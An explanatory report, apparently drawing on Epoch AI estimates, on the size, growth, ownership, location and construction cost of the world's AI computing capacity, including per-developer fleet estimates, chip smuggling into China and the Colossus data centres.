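Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready to install, and owners need time to install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay from recorded sale to use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before any cloud company receives them.

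Epoch AI estimates that, of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. It doesn't know which delay is more accurate. Counting data centres directly would avoid the problem, but Epoch AI's database of sites covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

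The total also includes retired chips, but this matters much less because sales have grown so quickly that most of the stock is new. In the January 2026 table, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower. Retirements would have a larger effect if sales levelled off, since older chips would then make up more of the stock.

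Epoch AI's count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch believes that together these account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

### Is compute doubling every seven months or every nine?

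In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October it reported that capacity had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Both rates describe growth in the amount of compute sold each quarter. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* fitted its trend to these quarterly sales, although its January headline sounds as if it refers to all the compute in existence. The rates differ mainly because they cover different years. In 2023, as H100 sales took off, quarterly sales of compute grew roughly sixfold, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. One year of sixfold growth followed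 by two years of 2.5-fold annual growth averages about 3.3-fold a year. The lower rate better describes the current pace.

The total stock of compute grows at a different rate from annual additions. In the example below, additions grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in each later year. The units are arbitrary, and the stock starts at zero.

| Year | Added during the year | Growth in additions | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
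|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0 times | 7 | 7.0 times |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5 times | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5 times | 59.5 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5 times | 153.3 | 2.6 times |

Growth in additions slows abruptly in year 3, but growth in the stock takes several years to approach the new rate. In Epoch AI's figures, which follow a similar path, the stock roughly tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Even if sales stopped rising and year 5 repeated year 4's additions of 37.5, the stock would still grow by 63%. A slowdown therefore shows up in quarterly sales much sooner than in the total.

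Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth in compute additions has continued to fall since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

### Which designers' chips make up the stock?

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of their computing capacity. The major designers had together shipped roughly 20 million chips, with an average computing capacity of about one Nvidia H100 each. Nvidia's chips averaged about 1.3 H100-equivalents, and other designers' chips averaged about 0.7.

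Google ranked second. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips amount to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5% of the total. Huawei made about 6% of the chips sold in 2025, but its combined output for 2024 and 2025 is about 3.5% of the world's computing capacity.

Google's share has probably risen since then. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but twice the computing power, because Broadcom was shipping more powerful models. If total sales that quarter were near the projected 8 million H100 equivalents, TPUs made up about a quarter of the computing power sold.

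Broadcom's accounts also point to rapid growth. Its AI chip and networking revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI just locked in Broadcom's Q3 earnings through 2028*, compared with about $20 billion in all of its 2025 financial year. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Not all of this growth comes from TPUs, because Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports. This makes it harder to estimate from Broadcom's revenue how many TPUs it has sold.

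## Who owns the chips, who uses them, and where are they?

Oracle, an American company, has an AI data centre in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Those chips would be American in a count by owner, Chinese in a count by user and Indonesian in a count by location. The owner collects the rent and loses money if the chips lose value. The user can train and run models, while the host country has to supply the power and can regulate the site.

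### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total. Roughly three quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPUs and the rest from Nvidia chips. Meta has a little over a tenth of the world total, and AMD supplied about a fifth of that.

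| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5.0 million | 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 million | 35% |
| Everyone else | about 5.8 million | 29% |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates. The other two are the result of applying the 71% share to a world total of 20 million, so they are approximate because both numbers are rounded. Amazon's Trainium2 chips account for about 0.9 million of the third row.

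Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 4.2 to 5.9 million for Google and 1.9 to 2.8 million for Meta. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which one owns more. Epoch AI explains that this is because part of each range comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise every buyer's estimated holdings together.

The "everyone else" row includes SpaceX, specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies and many smaller buyers. SpaceX's two Colossus sites near Memphis had about 0.55 million H100e at the end of 2025 and about 1.4 million by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, are reportedly interested in owning some, and Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026.

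Epoch AI counts chips sold to any company based in China as Chinese-owned, but leaves out smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. That implies about 1.3 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, or 6–7% of the world total. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The change followed a pause in official Nvidia exports after the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

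### How much compute OpenAI uses

OpenAI has published the total electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) when 2023 ended, tripled that to 0.6 GW over the following year, and reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), no other leading developer has disclosed its capacity over time in this way. To convert the 1.9 GW into computing power, Epoch AI estimates how much of the electricity reaches computing equipment, then works out which chips that electricity could run.

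| Step | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | – |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Adjustment for IT or facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Adjustment for errors in OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **Estimated IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Delay between chip sale and use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
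| Extra IT power beyond the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| **Estimated computing power** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million** |

In the first stage, the estimate depends most on what "capacity" means. OpenAI didn't specify whether its figure was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to IT power because technology companies usually quote that. If the figure were facility power, the IT power could be lower by a factor of up to 1.7, and OpenAI's fleet could be as small as about 1 million H100e. The 10% chance of this is why the range for IT power extends much further below the median than above it.

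The second stage relies on Nvidia's sales mix, because OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in 2025. OpenAI rents them on contracts that last several years, so chips it added in 2023 were probably still in its fleet two years later. The method therefore divides each year's added power among chip types according to the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s needing 1,000 watts each in one year, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. A developer that added 100 MW would then be credited with 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

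The delay between sale and use affects the result because Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips only around the end of 2024. With a longer delay, fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would be Blackwells, so each megawatt would supply less computing power. At the average of 945 H100e per megawatt for recent Nvidia chips, 1,950 MW would give 1.84 million H100e. That average excludes A100s, which do less computing per watt. The full model includes them and gives 1.74 million.

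Epoch AI checked this estimate against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year and divided that by the price of a GPU-hour at the time. If spending grew steadily at the 2.4-fold annual rate implied by these totals, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's spending model gives 1.64 million H100e for that date, which at $24 billion a year works out to about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

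The two results for 2025 differ by only 6%, but the match is partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending model's estimate is about a third higher than the power model's (506,000 H100e versus 384,000). The spending model's 90% range for 2025 is also wider, at 1.14 to 2.41 million. Epoch AI relies on the power figure because OpenAI disclosed it for a specific date, whereas using the spending figure requires converting a year's total into a year-end rate.

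Nvidia's annual report gives some further support. In it, Nvidia mentions that cloud purchases by "one AI research and deployment company" contributed meaningfully to its revenue, and OpenAI describes itself in those words. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI could use about 13% of the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025, a share large enough to merit a mention.

The 1.74 million figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to about 25%. Whether to count them depends on what the figure is used for. They ran OpenAI's models, but OpenAI couldn't redirect them to research and received only 20% of the revenue they brought in.

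### The other four developers

Epoch AI has published estimates for five developers, all American. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), it chose them because they probably had the most compute and because its researchers know the US industry better than the Chinese one.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Whether 1.9 GW means IT power |
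| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival supplied the power figure |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | How much of a new site was running |

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The chips are also harder to identify, because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounted for about half of the power, but raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the final estimate by only 15%.

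Other evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but according to the memo it had almost three quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, which could explain the gap. Satellite-based estimates of Amazon's data centres fit the higher figure better. A campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Another in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, was probably for Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented large numbers of other chips, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

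SpaceXAI is the easiest of the four to estimate because most of its compute was at two sites whose chip counts SpaceX has disclosed. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, which together equal about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for smaller sites and rented chips, bringing the total to about 615,000. Another version of its model gives 635,000 because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. SpaceXAI has since lost the use of some of these chips because SpaceX now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

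Compute is harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind had 57% of the other half. Together, these shares give DeepMind 46% of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

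Google's accounts only loosely support that guess. In 2025 Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of spending on central activities, mainly shared AI research, which is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google pays much less per unit of compute than OpenAI because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. A similar budget could therefore have bought more compute, though nobody outside Google knows how much of the money was spent on it. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

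At Meta, the competing use is recommending posts and advertisements to users. Meta's recommendation systems are large AI models, and the company credits them with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Later that year it hired heavily for Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised the division "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI assumes that the division used about half of Meta's running chips, with a "pretty rough" range of 33% to 80%, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

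### Where the rest of the compute went

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded from an earlier set of estimates that the five developers' share was probably under half.

A two-quarter delay would weaken this conclusion, because only 12 million H100e would be running. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall, because they start from chips that the parent companies own. The total for the five developers would then be about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of those running. Adding the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models could bring the share to about half. On most reasonable assumptions, the five developers therefore used between a third and a half of the world's running compute.

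Assuming the shorter delay, about 10 million H100e were used elsewhere. Google and Meta used up to 2.7 million of these outside their leading AI divisions, for advertising, recommendations, search and cloud customers. Some of that compute is also counted in Anthropic's estimate, because Anthropic used some of Google's cloud chips. Chinese companies had up to 2 million, including smuggled chips.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remaining 5 or 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that a large share went to smaller language-model developers and to companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Models for images, video, biology and robotics also need AI chips. Outsiders know little about how much compute Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI laboratories use.

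OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the running total calculated with the shorter delay. Their fleets grew faster than the world stock in 2025. OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's almost sixfold, though Anthropic's starting point of 209,000 H100e is a rough estimate based on spending.

### Research, training runs and inference

According to Epoch AI, which relied on reported spending, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. It spent about $8 billion on R&D compute, which corresponds to around 900,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year. R&D's share was higher in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

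"Research and development" includes both the final training run that produces a released model and the many smaller experiments developers run first to test designs, data and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that these experiments and other research took up most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. Developing a model therefore takes much more compute than its final training run.

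Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Meta's AI division had around 250,000 H100e at the start of that year, so the run occupied roughly 13% of its chips. The estimate for the division ranges from 124,000 to 480,000 H100e, but even at the low end, about three quarters of the chips would have been free for other work. This comparison ignores how long the run lasted.

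These splits are less certain than the fleet totals. Developers rarely publish them, and a chip can serve users during the day and run experiments at night. Spending is also an imperfect guide to chip numbers when some chips cost more to rent than others.

### Compute by country

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to estimates Epoch AI published in October 2026 with its AI Chip Imports explorer. The explorer uses customs records, because nearly every country outside Taiwan imports its AI chips, and adds data on domestic production, because China also makes its own.

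The 72% is not directly related to the hyperscalers' similar figure of 71%, because the hyperscalers own data centres in many countries and other companies own some of the chips in the United States.

The American share of new computing power has been rising. It was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's data. The newsletter also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip sent to China was about half as powerful as the average chip sent elsewhere.

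Counting individual supercomputers gives a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled a dataset of these machines and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Such a dataset misses machines their owners don't disclose, and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. Customs records don't depend on owners' disclosures, but they describe goods by broad category and value, so analysts must still work out which chips were shipped. Smugglers also have a strong incentive to misdescribe their goods.

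### Smuggling and offshore rental

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate draws on criminal indictments and press reports. It covers only chips that physically entered the country, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a customs-based count missed all the smuggled chips, adding the median would raise China's share of the 20 million H100e sold by about 3 percentage points, and adding the top of the range would raise it by 8 points.

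Customs records may still capture some smuggled chips, because two countries record each shipment. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference if exporters hid the chips from Malaysian officials but importers declared them in China. However, $3.2 billion would have bought fewer than 250,000 H100e at Nvidia's prices, so this route can explain only part of the median smuggling estimate.

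Offshore rental adds to the compute a country uses without adding to the compute located there. Chips in a Malaysian data centre count towards Malaysia's total by location, even if a Chinese developer is their only user. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supplied about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies in November 2026, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. If so, China can use 25% more compute than it has on its own soil, and a 10% share by location would become about 12.5% by use.

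Rented chips matter more for training leading models than this average suggests, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable for this work, and estimates that about a third of those are rented. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that Blackwell chips were used for six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies could obtain those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

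Epoch AI tracks data centres outside China with likely Chinese tenants, and about 94% of their compute is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam. The Johor and Batam sites added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. This growth may not continue, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies.

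ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and its revisions show how uncertain they are. In April 2026 it put rentals at more than a third of China's compute, then lowered the share to a fifth using a new model. An earlier ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up the chips China had bought, made, smuggled and rented, and reached 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A second author worked independently, starting from the compute that Chinese models need, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but the first author was confident only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude.

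ChinaTalk's November estimates imply that China holds around 12% of the world's stock, reasonably close to Epoch AI's customs-based share of 10%. If the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies rent are a fifth of their total, they have about 6 million, of which 4.8 million are in China, out of a world stock of roughly 40 million.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few large Chinese data centres that outsiders have studied in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. It has 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

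Epoch AI followed the construction in satellite images. It treated a building as operational once the structure looked complete and some rooftop cooling fans appeared to be turning. Moving fans leave coloured smears in the images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Cars parked outside and condensed water vapour above the cooling towers gave further clues.

| Date | What changed | Total H100e | Total IT power |
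|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Building 2 expected | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Building 6 expected | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the data center, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei installed its Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It also assumes that the racks are about 76% full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If the racks are emptier or the chips are older, the data center has less computing power than estimated.

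If those assumptions are right, Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,210 for a site full of Nvidia GB200s. Huawei's chips need roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated computing power, which is one reason comparing data centres by power alone would overstate the computing power of Chinese sites relative to American ones.

The 7% figure compares only two sites. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that China as a whole has about 14% as much AI compute as the United States. The difference between the sites would still matter to a developer that needs many chips in one place for a training run.

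### The public sector's shrinking share

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that industry's share of the computing power in their dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell to under 20%.

Industry held 40% of the computing capacity in the dataset in 2019 and 80% by 2025. The ratio of industry capacity to all other capacity therefore rose about sixfold, which could happen without public capacity shrinking. The exact shares depend on which machines the dataset includes, and it would omit secret government systems.

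The largest individual sites are also private. Since August 2024, the record for the most computing power in one AI data centre has passed between Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Epoch AI. A university or government agency that wants to work at that scale would probably have to rent from one of these companies.

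## What does a frontier cluster cost to build?

The largest AI data centres now cost roughly $40–50 billion each to build and equip. At the end of 2026, the two biggest by power were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that they cost about $47 billion and $39 billion, respectively. In early 2025, the leading AI supercomputer contained about $7 billion of hardware. Owners rarely publish the cost of a single site, so outsiders estimate it from chip counts, power capacity and typical prices.

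### From Summit to Colossus

The best record of the earlier years is the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The paper defines an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the peak speed of the fastest such system at the time. Pilz and his colleagues searched the web, company announcements and existing lists, and found about 500 such systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted growth trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran.

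| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |
| Power | 2.0 times |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in speed. Speed per chip rose faster in these systems than among AI chips in general, probably because the largest systems use the newest chips. Among AI chips in general, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.38 a year.

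Speed grew faster than cost, so each dollar of hardware bought about 1.3 times as much computing power as it had the year before. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, which matches Epoch AI's trend for hardware in general. The study used Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate costs, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The main risk in using it to estimate a trend in the leading systems is that some of those systems are missing. It includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, and it covers Google's systems poorly because Google discloses little about where it installs its TPUs.

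The study compares the leading machines at the start and end of its period. In 2019, the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Each chip could perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a combined peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A footnote in the study gives a figure ten times higher, which contradicts the main text. By March 2025, the leader was Colossus, now called Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It had about seven times as many chips as Summit, each about eight times as fast. Its hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, and it required 300 MW of power, or 1.5 kW per chip.

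Colossus was nearly 60 times as fast as Summit, but over six years that is growth of 1.9 times a year, well below the study's 2.5. Summit was exceptionally large for its time. Pilz and his colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were far above the later trend, and they say that including them would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. Starting in 2019 therefore makes growth look somewhat faster than starting earlier would.

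### Record sites since 2024

For the period since mid-2024, Epoch AI tracks the largest single data centre instead of the top ten supercomputers. The largest data centre's computing power has doubled every seven months, and its IT power every ten months. The table shows the main steps in this growth.

| Date | Site | H100e | IT power | Record set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 237 MW | Both |
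| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | Computing |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | Both |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 MW | Both |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 321 MW | Computing |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 626 MW | Both |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 910 MW | Both |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | under 910 MW | Computing |
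| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | 946 MW | Both |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Power |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | Both |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* shows New Carlisle still ahead on power on 6 November. A later Epoch AI ranking puts Colossus 2 back in front. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus has moved into second place for computing power, with 1.02 million H100 equivalents on only 824 MW.

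Between August 2024 and June 2026, the record for electrical power rose fourfold, while the record for computing power rose fourteenfold. Google's Papillion site had about 340 H100e per megawatt when it held the record, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

The evidence is too weak to show that growth has sped up since the period covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A seven-month doubling means growth of 3.3 times a year, compared with 2.5 in the earlier period, but the newer trend is based on only ten records, each of them an estimate. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, a range that includes the older rate.

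Some of the dates are assumptions. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and later if the cooling or power equipment isn't yet in place. The two trends also describe slightly different things. A data centre can be divided between several customers and jobs, so the largest site isn't necessarily the largest cluster used for a single training run.

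### Building Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

The two Colossus sites are the best-documented examples of how quickly a company can build at this scale. Work on Colossus 1 began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and 100,000 H100s were running by early September. xAI converted an empty Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a building. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the construction time at 122 days but wrongly describe the cluster as built from scratch.

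Electricity was the harder problem. Utilities told the company that a grid connection would take years, so it brought in mobile gas generators, according to the market-data firm Cleanview. In some other parts of the United States, the wait for grid power was more than five years.

Because xAI built the site quickly, it had to redo some of the work later. In September 2025, xAI was replacing the original air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI reduced its estimate of the site's working capacity from 276,000 H100e to 209,000. Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November, when it expected a third substation to start supplying power.

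Colossus 2 was built in stages. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces its growth using satellite images and SpaceX's IPO prospectus.

| Date | What changed | Total IT power | Modelled cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing began | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s running | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s added | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300s added | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
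| February 2027 | Third building expected | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The estimate for June 2026 comes from the prospectus. The equipment visible from above roughly supports it, since the cooling units could handle about 850 MW and the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW. By late 2026 the site had reached 1,246 MW, so part of the growth expected for February 2027 has already happened.

Even this project took longer than expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the site would pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, 12 months after work began. By the later estimates, it passed that mark only with the June expansion, after more than 15 months. That is still fast, since other sites were expected to take up to 3.6 years.

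### What one gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of that, $26 billion goes to servers and networking, and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works.

Chip prices and Nvidia's accounts give a rough split of the $26 billion. One gigawatt of IT power supports about 478,000 GB200 chips, which would cost about $18 billion at the middle of Epoch AI's price range. Between February and October 2025, Nvidia earned about 18 cents from networking for every dollar from compute, which suggests about $3 billion of networking equipment for these chips. The remaining $5 billion would pay for ordinary processors, storage, assembly and equipment from other suppliers.

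| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips | $18 billion |
| Networking | $3 billion |
| Rest of the servers | $5 billion |
| Building, cooling, power connection and land | $12 billion |
| **Total** | **$38 billion** |

The first three rows are less certain than their sum, because some chip prices include parts of the server and many buyers get some of their network equipment elsewhere.

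Cooling and power equipment make an AI data centre more expensive than a warehouse of the same size. Epoch AI notes that a rack of 72 GB200s draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't easily carry away that much heat, so the operator pipes liquid to the chips. Liquid cooling adds 7–10% to the construction costs that Epoch AI uses, or around $1 billion per gigawatt. The site also needs its own substations to lower the voltage of the incoming supply, and usually rows of diesel generators in case that supply fails.

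An independent figure for construction is a little lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction without chips at $8–12 billion per gigawatt in the United States and $5.5–6.5 billion in China, where labour is cheaper and building is quicker. At the midpoints, a Chinese developer would save about $4 billion per gigawatt. This is only about a tenth of the full cost of an American site, because most of the money goes on equipment.

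Published estimates of the cost of a gigawatt run from about $30 billion to more than $50 billion. Much of the difference comes from which equipment's power they count. Epoch AI's figure went from $44 billion in November 2025 to $38 billion now because the unit changed, not because the cost fell. The first figure is per gigawatt of server power. The second is per gigawatt of IT power, which also includes networking and other equipment outside the servers and is about 14% larger for the same cluster. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives just under $39 billion, close to the current figure.

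The next table applies the same conversion to the other ways of measuring power.

| Power that the gigawatt refers to | Cost per gigawatt | How it follows from $38 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | $27–32 billion | Divided by 1.2 to 1.4 |
| IT power | $38 billion | – |
| Server power | about $43 billion | Multiplied by 1.14 |
| Rated power of the chips alone (GB200) | about $66 billion | Multiplied by 1.74 |

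Totals of $30 billion and $60 billion could therefore describe the same site. Totals also differ in what they include. Low figures sometimes leave out the chips, and high ones may include a power plant. Epoch AI's model excludes power plants because it assumes that all electricity comes from the grid. At least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will have gas plants, and at least six will use closed-loop cooling that doesn't evaporate water. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* suggests that these choices will save time but make the sites more expensive.

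### New Carlisle and the cost per H100-equivalent

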